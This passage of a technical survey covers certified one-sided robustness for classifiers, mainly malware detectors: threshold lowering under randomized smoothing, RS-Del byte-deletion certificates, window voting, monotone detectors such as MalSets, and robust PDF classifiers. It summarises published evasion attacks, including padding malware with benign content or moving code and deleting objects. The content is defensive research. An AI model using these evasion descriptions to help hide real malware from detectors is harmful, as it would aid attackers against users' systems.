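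The equal-accuracy slice isn't a matched comparison either, because the benign pass rate varies between methods. With cats as the harmful class, the feature-convex filter flags about 32% of the dogs and the Cayley filter about 24%. The Cayley filter also detects more unaltered cats, so it is better on both measures when there is no attack. At larger $\ell_1$ radii, the feature-convex filter may certify more cats. Its owner would then need to know how many dogs the Cayley filter passes once its threshold is low enough to certify the same number of cats. Measuring this would not have required retraining the existing networks.

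The results show that a one-sided design can provide strong $\ell_1$ certificates very quickly, but they are not evidence that it recovers clean accuracy. The symmetric Cayley network had or tied for the highest clean accuracy on each of the three datasets where Pfrommer and colleagues tested it.

### Later designs and current accuracy

Three of the same researchers soon removed the restriction to a convex benign region. *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks* defines the score as the minimum of several convex functions, each the maximum of several linear ones. An input passes if any of the convex functions is at or below the threshold, so the benign region is a union of convex sets and can have almost any shape. Every ReLU network can be rewritten in this form, though possibly with a great many pieces.

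The lowest score within a convex perturbation set is then the smallest of the convex functions' minima, each of which convex optimisation can find exactly. In the circle example, an exact method would certify the full distance of 1.83 instead of 1.24. The paper combines the searches into a single convex problem and tests the method on MNIST, with 3 as the protected digit and a score built from 15 functions of 15 linear pieces each. The method certified larger $\ell_\infty$ radii than α,β-CROWN did on a small standard network with similar clean accuracy, and took 0.48 seconds per check, compared with 3.67 for α,β-CROWN. But the new design was trained against attacks of size up to 0.05 and the standard network against attacks up to 0.3, so the larger radii may not come from exact certification alone. The paper has no results on photographs.

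*Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions* (2026) describes networks for broader families of functions. Quasiconvex scores would not help a filter much, because their benign regions are still convex by definition. Semiconvex scores look more promising because they can have non-convex benign regions. A semiconvex function becomes convex when a quadratic term $\frac{\rho}{2}\|x\|_2^2$ is added to it, and the tangent-plane argument still works for $\ell_2$ changes if the lower bound is reduced by $\frac{\rho}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2$. The paper studies how well these networks approximate functions and does not evaluate them as certified filters.

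No later work appears to have raised the accuracy of feature-convex classifiers on these benchmarks. *Provably Robust Machine Learning through Structure-Aware Computation* (Anderson, 2024) repeats the 2023 results with the same figures and tables, so 68.0% on cats and dogs still seems to be the best published accuracy for a regularised network of this type.

Symmetric methods have advanced further. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) develops length-preserving layers like those in the Cayley network. One of its networks reached 71% clean accuracy and 47% certified accuracy on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, which the paper considers underperforming. These figures are not directly comparable with 68.0%, because cats and dogs are among the hardest CIFAR-10 classes to tell apart and the certificates cover different perturbation sets, but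 the ten-class task has a chance accuracy of only 10%, compared with 50% for two classes.

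## Malware experiments with bounded edits and a lowered alarm threshold

The simplest way to make a certified filter favour catching harmful inputs is to lower its alarm threshold, which requires no new architecture or retraining. For filters based on randomized smoothing, a short formula gives the effect on the certificates. Experiments on malware detectors measure the effect on misses and false alarms.

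### The effect on a smoothed filter

Suppose a filter with Gaussian smoothing flags an input when its share of harmful votes, $p$, exceeds the threshold $t$. The certified radius is the distance $d$ at which the worst-case share, $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$, falls to $t$:

$$r = \sigma\big[\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(t)\big].$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.90$, lowering the threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.159 increases the radius from 0.64 to 1.14. The increase of 0.50 comes entirely from the term in $t$, so it is the same for every harmful input that the filter already flagged. The filter now also flags harmful inputs with vote shares between 0.159 and 0.5, which it previously missed.

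The second threshold also causes false alarms on benign inputs in the same band. A benign input with a harmful vote share of 0.2 passes at the first threshold, but the filter flags it at the second. A benign input with a share of 0.05 passes at both, but its certified radius shrinks from 0.82 to 0.32.

These numbers are an example of the half-radius result. A harmful input has a certificate at radius 1 under the lower threshold exactly when it had one at radius 0.5 under the old threshold. A benign input still passes only if its old certificate reached 0.5. Changing the threshold is enough to give a smoothed filter this one-sided protection, without the intractable search that the general conversion needs. The number of added false alarms depends on how much benign traffic lies in the band, which the formula does not determine.

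### Certificates from deleting bytes

Gaussian noise does not suit programs. Byte values are codes, so 116 and 117 can have unrelated meanings, and attackers also insert and delete bytes, which changes the file's length. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies malware detectors against changes within a Levenshtein distance of $r$, meaning any combination of up to $r$ insertions, deletions and substitutions.

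Huang and colleagues' detector makes 1,000 copies of a file and deletes each byte of each copy independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, typically 99.5%. MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, then classifies what is left of each copy. They trained it on files with bytes deleted the same way. The detector uses another 4,000 copies to compute a lower confidence bound on the vote share, so the certificates hold with 95% probability.

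Random deletion alone can protect against substitutions because it may remove every substituted byte. If an attacker substitutes $r$ bytes, this happens with probability $p_{\text{del}}^r$, and the remaining bytes then have the same distribution as they would for the original file. In all other cases, the attacker might at worst turn every malicious vote into a benign one, so a malicious vote share of $\mu$ can fall by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^r$. Huang and colleagues use the longest sequence of bytes that the two files have in common to prove that this bound also covers $r$ edits of mixed kinds.

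The verdict is safe while the guaranteed share, $\mu - 1 + p_{\text{del}}^r$, is at least the share $\nu$ that the verdict needs. The certified radius is therefore

$$r^\star = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1 + \nu - \mu)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Huang and colleagues subtract a separate decision threshold from each class's vote share before choosing the winner, which lets them favour the malicious class. If the two thresholds add up to 1, $\nu$ is $t$ for a malicious verdict and $1 - t$ for a benign one.

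Here, lowering the alarm threshold $t$ increases the radius more for some files than for others. With $p_{\text{del}} = 99.5\%$, lowering $t$ from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the radius from 138 to 597 edits if every copy votes malicious, but only from 101 to 378 if 90% do. Even with a unanimous vote, the radius cannot exceed $\log t / \log p_{\text{del}}$.

### Larger certificates at the same false-alarm rate

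Huang and colleagues tested a range of thresholds on Sleipnir2, a collection of about 35,000 malicious and 35,000 benign Windows files. Lowering the alarm threshold would normally have raised the false-alarm rate, so they also raised the threshold MalConv uses to classify each copy until the false-alarm rate was back at 0.5%. A copy then needed a higher score to count as a malicious vote, but fewer such votes were enough to flag the file.

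| Alarm threshold | Misses | False alarms | Median radius, malicious files | Median radius, benign files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8% | 0.5% | 137 | 137 |
| 10% | 6.8% | 0.5% | 455 | 20 |
| 5% | 6.6% | 0.5% | 578 | 10 |
| 1% | 7.1% | 0.5% | 582 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 6.9% | 0.5% | 506 | 0 |

At a threshold of 5%, the median radius for malicious files was more than four times as large as at 50%, with no increase in misses or false alarms. The lower threshold weakened the benign certificates, but a one-sided filter does not need them. A benign verdict at this threshold cannot have a radius above 10, so the malicious files with radii of 578 or more must all have been detected correctly. The certified detection rate at 578 edits was therefore about 50%, and the benign pass rate was 99.5%.

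The gains stop at very low thresholds because the votes become less unanimous. The median malicious file's vote share, calculated backwards from the formula, was about 99.5% at the 5% threshold, 96% at the 1% threshold and 93% at the 0.5% threshold. The stricter test for each copy probably explains the decline.

The geometry of one-sided protection accounts for only a factor of two in the fourfold gain. By the half-radius result, if a filter has one-sided certificates at 578 edits, some symmetric filter has certificates at 289 edits for the same malicious files and for all the benign files that pass. The rest of the gain comes from avoiding a limit in RS-Del's formula, which never certifies more than 138 edits at a threshold of 50%.

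A symmetric detector can raise that ceiling by deleting more bytes. With 99.9% deletion and a threshold of 50%, the median radius over both classes was 688, but clean accuracy fell from 96.5% to 83.7%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, this corresponds to detecting roughly 70% of unaltered malware. The one-sided detector, with its lowered threshold, had radii of a similar size and detected 93%.

This is still not a matched comparison, and the medians do not show which detector did better. At 578 edits, the detector with the lowered threshold certified about half of the malware, while the one with heavier deletion could have certified any share up to about 70%.

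The accuracy figures may also overstate the method's performance. Huang and colleagues took all the benign files in Sleipnir2 from a single Windows 7 installation with over 300 software packages. They suggest that detection may be "easy" on their datasets, perhaps because file size or byte frequencies survive heavy deletion. Their other dataset, VTFeed, contains files that people submitted to the scanning service VirusTotal over two weeks in 2020. On VTFeed, 99% deletion reduced clean accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9% and gave a median radius of only 68. Huang and colleagues did not vary the alarm threshold on VTFeed because its terms of use did not allow them to put it on the computing cluster.

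### Certified edits and real attacks

Huang and colleagues also measured how many edits published attacks make. The medians on Sleipnir2 were:

| Attack | Method | Median edits |
|---|---|---|
| HField | Changes unimportant header fields | 17 bytes |
| HDOS | Changes unused bytes in an old part of the header | 58 bytes |
| Disp | Moves pieces of code to a new section | 17.2 KB |
| Slack | Overwrites bytes that have no function | 34.7 KB |
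| GAMMA | Adds sections taken from benign files | 2.10 MB |

A radius of 578 covers typical cases of the two header attacks, but neither attack evaded an ordinary MalConv detector on more than 1% of files. The stronger attacks make at least 30 times as many edits as the certificates cover.

Small edits can matter more for other kinds of detector. Huang and colleagues ran a set of hand-written detection rules on a sample of VTFeed and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, so changing those bytes would avoid the match. They also tested a version of their method that deletes whole machine instructions and certifies against edits to instructions instead of bytes. Its median certificate covered 137 edited instructions, which allows somewhat larger changes than 137 bytes, and its clean accuracy was 96.8%.

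Lowering the threshold further cannot close the gap, because the certified radius grows only with the logarithm of $1/t$. At 99.5% deletion, certifying 17.2 KB of edits would require a threshold below $10^{-37}$. Certifying the same edits at a 50% threshold would require deleting all but about 40 bytes of each megabyte of MalConv's input.

Smoothing lowered the success rates of some attacks beyond the certified range and raised others. Huang and colleagues attacked a smoothed detector with 97% deletion and equal thresholds. When the attacker had full access to the detector, Disp succeeded on 57% of Sleipnir2 files, down from 74% for ordinary MalConv, and on 75% of VTFeed files, down from 94%. Slack's success rate fell from 96% to 44% on VTFeed but rose from 58% to 85% on Sleipnir2. GAMMA's fell from 99% to 54% on Sleipnir2 but rose from 76% to 100% on VTFeed.

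### Votes from separate pieces of a file

Other defences certify much larger edits by assuming that the attacker makes them in one place. They cut the file into $N$ pieces, classify each piece separately and count the votes. An altered block can affect only the pieces it touches. If it touches at most $\Delta$ pieces, a filter that flags files with more than a share $t$ of malicious votes has a certificate whenever

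$$n_m - \Delta > tN,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of malicious votes. Nothing in this calculation is random, so the certificate is certain. Lowering $t$ from one half to one quarter would let every flagged file withstand $N/4$ more changed votes, a uniform gain like that of Gaussian smoothing. The two main studies of this approach both used majority votes, with ties counting as malicious, and did not test lower thresholds.

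*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides a 2 MB input into 4 to 24 windows. On recent files, the 4-window version had 98.2% clean accuracy, close to ordinary MalConv's 98.6%, but only 12.2% certified accuracy when the attacker could change two windows. With 24 windows, clean accuracy was 90.2% and certified accuracy, also for two changed windows, was 54.0%. The 24-window certificate covers a smaller attack, because a block that touches at most two windows wherever it is placed can be about 500 KB long with 4 windows but only about 85 KB with 24.

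Saha and colleagues pool malicious and benign files in these figures, but the result for 4 windows can be separated by class. A benign file needs a lead of more than four votes to be certified against two changed votes, which is impossible with four windows, so all the certified files must be malicious. Since the dataset has equal numbers of each class, the certified detection rate was about 24%. The result for 24 windows can't be separated this way.

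*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) uses much smaller pieces (512 to 4,096 bytes) and also certifies against inserted content. An insertion would normally shift everything after it into different pieces. To prevent this, the method pads the header and each section of the program to a whole number of pieces. Content inserted between sections then adds new votes without changing the old ones, so a file can withstand about twice as many inserted pieces as overwritten ones. An insertion in the middle of a section would still shift the rest of that section.

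With 512-byte pieces and MalConv, clean accuracy was 96.1%. Certified accuracy was 88.2% when the attacker could overwrite a block one-fifth the size of the file and 85.6% when the attacker could insert a block half the file's size. It fell to zero once the inserted block was as large as the file, because the new pieces could then outvote the original ones.

These figures also pool the two classes, but Gibert and colleagues report certified rates for 500 malicious files under specific attacks. They certified 93.4% of the files against a version of GAMMA with a cap on the inserted content, and 81.6% against an attack that combined several methods. Their detector caught 85.2% of the files under the combined attack, compared with 33.0% for ordinary MalConv. These certificates therefore cover changes as large as those in some real attacks, but only if the changes are confined to a few blocks.

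The weak point is the false-alarm rate, which Gibert and colleagues do not report. Their detector caught 96.8% of the 500 malicious files before any attack. If that sample is typical, the detector's overall accuracy of 96.1% implies that it flagged about 5% of benign files. Huang and colleagues put the usual limit on a malware detector's false-alarm rate at 0.1% to 1%. Meeting that limit would require a higher threshold, either for the whole file or for each piece, which would probably eliminate some certificates.

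Gibert and colleagues also compare their method with RS-Del, which caught 66.0% of the files under the combined attack. This comparison may be unfair, because Gibert and colleagues describe deleting 3% of the bytes, "as in their original papers", whereas Huang and colleagues deleted 97% and kept 3% in their own attack tests. If that description is accurate, the comparison used far weaker smoothing than Huang and colleagues did.

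The table sets the three defences side by side.

| Defence | Changes covered | Clean performance | Certified result | Classes reported separately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 5% threshold | 578 edits anywhere | 93.4% of malicious and 99.5% of benign files correct | About half of malicious files | Yes |
| Saha and colleagues, 24 windows | One block of about 85 KB | 90.2% of all files correct | 54.0% of all files | No |
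| Gibert and colleagues, 512-byte pieces | One inserted block, half the file's size | 96.1% of all files correct | 85.6% of all files | Only for malicious files under specific attacks |

### Certified detectors in a 2026 benchmark

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to groups of features instead of raw bytes, hiding some groups and adding noise to others. The method targets metamorphic malware, which rewrites its own code to avoid detection.

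In the broadest comparison, *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 detectors on the same roughly 600,000 files. Of these, 24 were smoothed versions of four neural networks, including versions that delete bytes and versions that vote over pieces of a file. The robustness score, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how well detection holds up as attacks grow from a few bytes to several megabytes.

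Smoothing did not reliably improve the scores. The most robust network, BBDnn, scored 0.79 without smoothing and between 0.45 and 0.62 with it. MalConv scored 0.18 without smoothing and at most 0.14 with it. The other two networks scored close to zero without smoothing. Most of their smoothed versions scored higher, but none exceeded 0.19. A conventional detector that uses hand-designed features and has no certificates scored highest, at 0.80.

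Ponte and colleagues attribute the poor results to attacks like GAMMA, which add so much benign content that many of the votes become benign. BBDnn may have had an advantage because it reads only the first 100 KB of a file, so it ignores much of what these attacks add. The smoothed detectors also had an advantage, because they were tested only against attacks designed for other detectors, since attacking them directly would have taken too much computation.

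The benchmark does not measure certified detection rates. Measuring them would have required about 4,000 copies of each file for the byte-deletion method. Even with 100 copies, that method took roughly two to three seconds per file on an ordinary processor, compared with about a hundredth of a second for the fastest piece-voting detectors.

Ponte and colleagues set the thresholds of the ordinary detectors to give 1% false alarms but left the smoothed ones at a majority vote, reasoning that changing their output might interfere with the certificates. The benchmark therefore compares detectors at different false-alarm rates and includes no smoothed detector with a threshold chosen to favour detecting malicious files. The precaution was unnecessary, because the formulas above describe exactly how changing the threshold alters the size of the certificates. Huang and colleagues had already adjusted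 two thresholds at once to hold false alarms at 0.5%.

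## Malware tests over time of detectors that added content cannot fool

Adding content to a file can never lower the harmfulness score that a monotone detector gives it, so an attacker cannot hide a malicious file from the detector by adding megabytes of benign material. Certificates that cover only a few hundred edited bytes do not rule out this attack. But monotone detectors can make almost no use of evidence that a file is benign. Experiments since 2018 have measured how much this reduces detection, some by training on older files and testing on newer ones.

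### Attacks that only add content

Windows programs can contain sections that never run, and an attacker can fill such a section with whatever makes the file look benign. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, did this to 1,000 malicious files, and 95.4% of them got past the detector MalConv. Adding the 41 most benign-looking byte sequences got every malicious file past a second detector, which looks for short byte sequences. Spam filters have the same weakness. With full knowledge of an ordinary filter, the researchers got all the spam in a 2007 collection past it by adding only four words per message.

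Removing content is harder for the attacker than adding it, because removal may stop the malware from working. Fleshman and colleagues cite a survey of attacks on PDF malware detectors in which nine out of ten studies only added content.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, explain why a limit on the size of the change is unrealistic for malware. If a fraudulent email includes a bank's logo, the attacker can alter the logo only slightly, because the victim has to recognise it. But nobody looks at the bytes of a program, so malware that has doubled in size is as useful to the attacker as the original, provided it still runs.

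### Robustness without a distance

Gimenez and colleagues therefore replace distance with an order. They write $P \preceq P'$ if the attacker can turn program $P$ into program $P'$ using the allowed transformations, as many times as needed. The perturbation set of $P$ is then every $P'$ with $P \preceq P'$. A detector with score $g$ and alarm threshold $t$ is robust if, whenever $P \preceq P'$,

$$g(P) > t \;\Rightarrow\; g(P') > t.$$

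This definition is one-sided, since it places no condition on programs that pass.

Most detectors compute a list of features $\varphi(P)$ and then a score $g(P) = h(\varphi(P))$. Gimenez and colleagues prove that such a detector is robust if both steps are monotone. The features are monotone if no allowed transformation can lower any of them, so that $P \preceq P'$ implies $\varphi(P) \le \varphi(P')$. The classifier $h$ is monotone if raising a feature never lowers the score. Together these give $g(P) \le g(P')$, so if $g(P)$ is above $t$, $g(P')$ is too. The number of functions that a program imports is a reasonable monotone feature, because an attacker can easily import more functions but cannot easily drop the ones the malware uses.

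They also prove a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. Their proof assumes that the score of a robust detector never falls, which is more than the definition requires. With a threshold of 0.5, a score may fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the verdict. The result still holds for verdicts, because the verdict itself can serve as the only feature, with 1 for "flag" and 0 for "pass". No allowed transformation can lower this feature from 1 to 0, and the classifier that flags programs with a value of 1 is monotone. So a designer who considers only monotone detectors excludes no robust set of verdicts. But the converse does not help to find good features, because this construction needs a robust detector to start with.

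### Why benign files cannot have certificates too

An attacker who can add unlimited content can turn any two files into the same larger file, so no detector can certify both a harmful file and a benign one. A single certified harmful file therefore reduces the certified benign pass rate to zero. Let $P \cup Q$ be a file that contains everything in $P$ and everything in $Q$. If a detector had certificates for all files, its verdicts would satisfy

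$$f(P) = f(P \cup Q) = f(Q),$$

so it would give every file the same verdict. One-sided certification is the only way to protect harmful files against unlimited additions and still let anything through.

This also means that there is no useful symmetric detector to compare with, so the experiments below compare monotone detectors with unprotected ones. They measure how much performance one-sided protection loses, whereas the image experiments measured how much better it performs than protecting every class.

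### The evidence a monotone detector gives up

Suppose a simple classifier adds 3 points if an app can send text messages, subtracts 2 if it contains a well-known messaging library, and flags apps that score above 2. An ordinary messaging app has both features, scores 1 and passes. Malware with only the first feature scores 3 and gets flagged, but its author can add the library to evade detection. A monotone classifier cannot subtract points for the library, so if it flags the malware, it must also flag the messaging app.

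Fleshman and colleagues enforce this rule by setting negative weights to zero after each training step. Training pushes the weights of benign features towards zero, so benign files affect only how much evidence of malware the detector needs before it raises an alarm.

A monotone detector can still use evidence that a program is benign if the attacker cannot fake it. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) use a feature that equals 1 when a program lacks a given trusted company's digital signature. An attacker can easily strip a signature, which raises the feature to 1, but presumably cannot get the company to sign malware. The researchers accept only well-known signers with at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data. This precaution is sensible because attackers do obtain valid certificates.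 Microsoft gives the example of LockerGoga, a ransomware family with digitally signed variants, and says that the monotone models in its Defender antivirus ignore certificates.

### Features that fall when a file grows

A monotone classifier offers no guarantee if the attacker can lower its features. Suppose a suspicious byte value makes up 10% of a 1,000-byte file. Appending 1,000 other bytes reduces the proportion to 5%, so a monotone classifier whose score rises with that proportion may give the file a lower score. EMBER, a widely used set of several thousand features for Windows programs, includes histograms of such proportions.

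Gimenez and colleagues compared EMBER with 40 features they chose by hand because attackers would find them hard to reduce. They trained on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign programs, then ran eight published attacks on 200 malicious programs that each model had detected. In the table, AUC is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 50%. "Resisted" is the share of the 200 programs for which every attack failed.

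| Model | AUC, hand-picked features | Resisted | AUC, EMBER | Resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

On EMBER, the monotone models resisted slightly fewer attacks than the ordinary ones and had lower AUC. On the hand-picked features, they resisted every attack, but so did the ordinary network, and the ordinary trees resisted nearly all of them. The monotone constraint provided a proof of robustness but lowered AUC by 16 to 21 points, with almost no measurable gain against these eight attacks. The attacks did not use the models' internal workings, so a better-informed attacker might have widened the difference between the monotone and ordinary models.

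Choosing features automatically, instead of using only forty, recovered much of the AUC. Gimenez and colleagues kept only the EMBER features whose values never decreased in any of 1,033 recorded attacks. Monotone boosted trees using these features had an AUC of 86.7% and still resisted every attack. The guarantee covers only transformations like those recorded.

Features that are not monotone individually can sometimes be combined into one that is. If an attacker replaces a call to the Windows function CreateFile with a call to CreateFileEx, one count falls and the other rises, but their sum stays the same. Gimenez and colleagues designed a network, ERDALT, to learn such combinations from recorded attacks. It had an AUC of 93.0% and resisted 96.0% of attacks. Incer and colleagues combined features by hand, using a single feature for two ways of importing a library because an attacker can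 easily switch between them.

The non-negative version of MalConv had a less obvious problem of this kind. When Fleshman and colleagues added content to malicious files, only 0.6% got past it, but in theory none should have. MalConv pads short files to a fixed length with a special end-of-file value, and the network had learned to treat this padding as slightly malicious, probably because the malicious training files were shorter on average. Appended content replaces some of the padding and so removes a little of the evidence that the file is malicious. Even random bytes had this effect. Fleshman and colleagues suggest keeping the padding's representation fixed at zero.

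Later attacks were more effective. *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites several studies that found non-negative MalConv vulnerable to appended content. The paper's detector consists of a graph network and a classifier, and constraining the weights of only one was not enough to stop injected benign code from fooling the detector.

### Detection lost at a fixed false-alarm rate

Fleshman and colleagues trained their malware detectors on two million files and tested them on 80,000. The non-negative constraint reduced MalConv's detection rate on unaltered malware from 97.2% to 88.8%, and the byte-sequence detector's from 98.7% to 88.5%. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that roughly half of the test files were malicious. If so, false-alarm rates barely changed, at about 9% for both versions of MalConv and 8% for both versions of the other detector. This is close to a matched comparison, so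 the drop of 8 to 10 points approximates how much detection is lost by protecting against added content. However, these false-alarm rates are too high for any antivirus product.

On the 2007 collection, their spam filter's detection rate fell from 99.9% to 94.0%, and by the same calculation its false alarms rose from about 0.2% to 7% of legitimate mail. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) reports a non-negative malware network with only 0.75% false alarms and 6.29% misses, so the constraint does not always lead to many false alarms.

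Incer and colleagues ran a more realistic test with 1.1 million programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. They kept 8 of 13 categories of features, dropping those that an attacker could easily change, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. At each of five dates, they trained boosted trees on 500,000 earlier scans and tested them on the next 40,000. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 1%.

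On average, the ordinary trees detected 74.6% of malware with 0.9% false alarms, and the monotone trees detected 61.9% with 1.0%. Incer and colleagues call this 13-point difference the cost of security. The difference ranged from 8 to 20 points depending on the date. Some of it comes from the features dropped for the monotone trees, because the ordinary trees used all 13 feature categories.

Both kinds of detector deteriorated without retraining. By June 2014, trees trained on data up to March 2013 detected less than half of the malware and raised false alarms on about 4% of benign files. The ordinary detector's lead in detection had shrunk to 2 percentage points. Among trees trained in November 2013 or later, the lead was still 11 or 12 points, so age does not reliably remove it.

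### Adding a monotone detector to an ordinary one

A filter can avoid most of this drawback by using both detectors and flagging a file when either one does. Malware that the monotone detector flags keeps its certificate, because added content cannot change that result and the ordinary detector cannot override it. The filter can also use benign evidence, but only for files that the monotone detector passes.

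Incer and colleagues tested this combination at the same five dates. They set the monotone part to about 0.5% false alarms, which left room for those of the ordinary part. These are the averages of their results:

| Detector | Unaltered malware detected | Certified detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trees | 74.6% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Monotone trees | 61.9% | 61.9% | 1.0% |
| Flag if either does | 75.2% | 56.0% | 1.0% |

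The combination certified detection of 56% of malware. It detected no less malware than the ordinary trees, and its false alarm rate was only about 0.1 points higher. Compared with the monotone trees, its certified detection was 6 points lower and its ordinary detection was 13 points higher. An attacker who adds content may still be able to evade the ordinary part, which catches a further 19% of malware.

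Microsoft adopted a similar arrangement in late 2018, when it followed Incer and colleagues' work and added monotone models to Defender alongside its existing classifiers. It acknowledges that the monotone models detect less malware overall, but says that one of them protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that its other models miss. It does not give false-alarm rates. Microsoft uses a further trained model to combine the classifiers' scores, instead of flagging a file whenever any classifier does. Such a model could let a low score from an ordinary classifier outweigh a high score from a monotone one, in which case the final verdict would not have a certificate.

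Monotone detectors can also be useful when nobody is attacking. In *Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection*, Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2018) classify programs by logs of their behavior, aiming to stop malware before it finishes running. The log only grows, so a monotone score never falls during a run. On complete logs, an ordinary network had an AUC of 0.999998, compared with 0.987 to 0.994 for three monotone models. They then judged each program by its highest score during the run, because an alarm at any point would stop the program. The monotone models' results were unchanged, but the ordinary network's AUC dropped to 0.511, barely better than guessing, on a sample of 1,000 logs.

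### PDF detectors with verified properties

A detector can also learn to resist added content without being monotone by design. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained networks with bounds on the worst-case loss, which they computed with a refined form of interval analysis. They applied the bounds only to malicious files, so the training was one-sided.

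A PDF file is a tree of objects. Chen and colleagues measure an attack by the number of main branches it changes, and the files in their data have up to 42. Inserting a thousand pages counts as one change, because all pages belong to the same branch. The network's inputs are 3,514 yes-or-no features. Each feature records whether the tree contains a particular path, and insertions can only turn a "no" into a "yes". The table gives the false-alarm rate and the certified detection rates for three kinds of attack.

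| Detector | False alarms | Insertions in one branch | Insertions anywhere | Deletions in one branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 90.3% |
| Network trained for changes in one branch | 0.56% | 91.9% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Network trained for insertions anywhere | 1.93% | 91.9% | 99.2% | 62.7% |
| Network trained for all three | 1.89% | 99.0% | 89.0% | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees (1,000 trees) | 1.78% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 8.8% |

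The 91.9% in the third row must be too low, because a certificate against insertions anywhere also covers insertions in one branch.

Certifying 99% of malware against unlimited insertions lowered the benign pass rate from 99.9% to about 98%, which raised the number of false alarms among the 2,698 benign test files from 2 to around 50. The collection seems easy, since monotone trees lost far more detection in Incer and colleagues' much larger test.

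The monotone trees satisfy full monotonicity, so their scores can never fall when content is added to any file. The third network only had to satisfy one-sided robustness, which means keeping malicious files above the threshold when content is added. This looser requirement did not reduce false alarms. The network had four more than the trees, a negligible difference given how much the two models differ in other ways.

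Monotone trees are vulnerable to deletions. Chen and colleagues exploited this with an attack that moves the malicious code to another place in the PDF where it will still run, and deletes other objects. A sandbox confirmed that the altered files were still malicious. Every test file evaded a detector with 100 monotone trees after at most 10 feature changes. Two attacks that repeatedly mutated malicious PDFs and checked them in the sandbox also evaded the network trained for changes in one branch, but they had to change at least 159 features. The network trained for all three properties still detected 44% of the files after three weeks of attacks.

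### MalSets

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, try to reduce the performance lost to monotonicity by changing how a detector combines its evidence. Their detector, MalSets, treats an Android app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls.

Earlier neural networks for such data check an app against a fixed list, often of 10,000 strings. The first layer in effect learns a vector for each listed string and adds up the vectors of those present in the app. Adding benign strings can therefore cancel the evidence from malicious ones. If a malicious string contributes 3 to some position in the sum and each benign string contributes $-1$, adding five benign strings reduces the total at that position to $-2$.

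MalSets keeps the largest value instead of the sum. A small network turns each string $s$ into a vector $u(s)$ of 200 numbers, and the app's vector has the entries

$$r_j(S) = \max_{s \in S} u_j(s),$$

where $S$ is the app's set of strings. In the example, the maximum remains 3 however many benign strings the attacker adds. The harmfulness score is a weighted sum with non-negative weights,

$$g(S) = b + \sum_j w_j\, r_j(S), \qquad w_j \ge 0.$$

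If the attacker adds a set of strings $A$, each entry becomes the larger of $r_j(S)$ and $r_j(A)$, so neither the entries nor the score can decrease.

Max-pooling and the constrained final layer are both necessary. With max-pooling but an ordinary final layer, the strongest attack still got 96.5% of previously detected malware past the detector by raising entries with negative weights. Constraining the final layer of DeepDrebin, an older network that adds up its vectors, did not protect against this attack either.

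The network that processes individual strings needs no constraint, which is the main advantage over earlier non-negative networks. It can learn that one part of a string makes another part harmless. An attacker cannot exploit this by adding more strings, because the network processes each string separately.

MalSets also replaces the fixed list of strings with a general text-embedding model from OpenAI, which can represent strings that did not exist at training time. In Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period never appeared in the training year, and a list of 10,000 strings covered a median of 27% of an app's strings.

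A short list of recognisable strings is especially harmful to a monotone detector. If a benign app contains every string that the detector can recognise in some malicious app, the benign app must score at least as high, so the detector cannot flag the malware without also raising a false alarm. Herzog and colleagues appear to find such overlap for 32% of malware with a list of 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 and 3% when the detector reads every string.

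### Thirty months of Android apps

Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps from the Google Play store, dated 2021 to 2024. They counted an app as malware if at least two antivirus products on VirusTotal flagged it, which was true of about one in ten. They trained the detectors on the apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Every month, they updated each detector with the correct labels for the 400 new apps it was least certain about, as if a human analyst had checked them.

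The attackers had a store of 33,280 pieces of code from benign apps and could add up to 100 pieces to each malicious app. Two of the five attackers chose pieces at random, two used feedback from the detector, and one had full knowledge of the model. Herzog and colleagues calculated how each piece would change an app's strings instead of building and running every altered app.

The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. The last column gives the share of detected malware that the attacker with full knowledge got past the unprotected version. None of the five attackers got anything past the monotone versions, as the proof guarantees.

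| Design | F1, unprotected | F1, monotone | Evasion, unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets design, all strings | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% |
| MalSets design, 10,000 strings | 42.9 | 35.0 | 97.1% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% |
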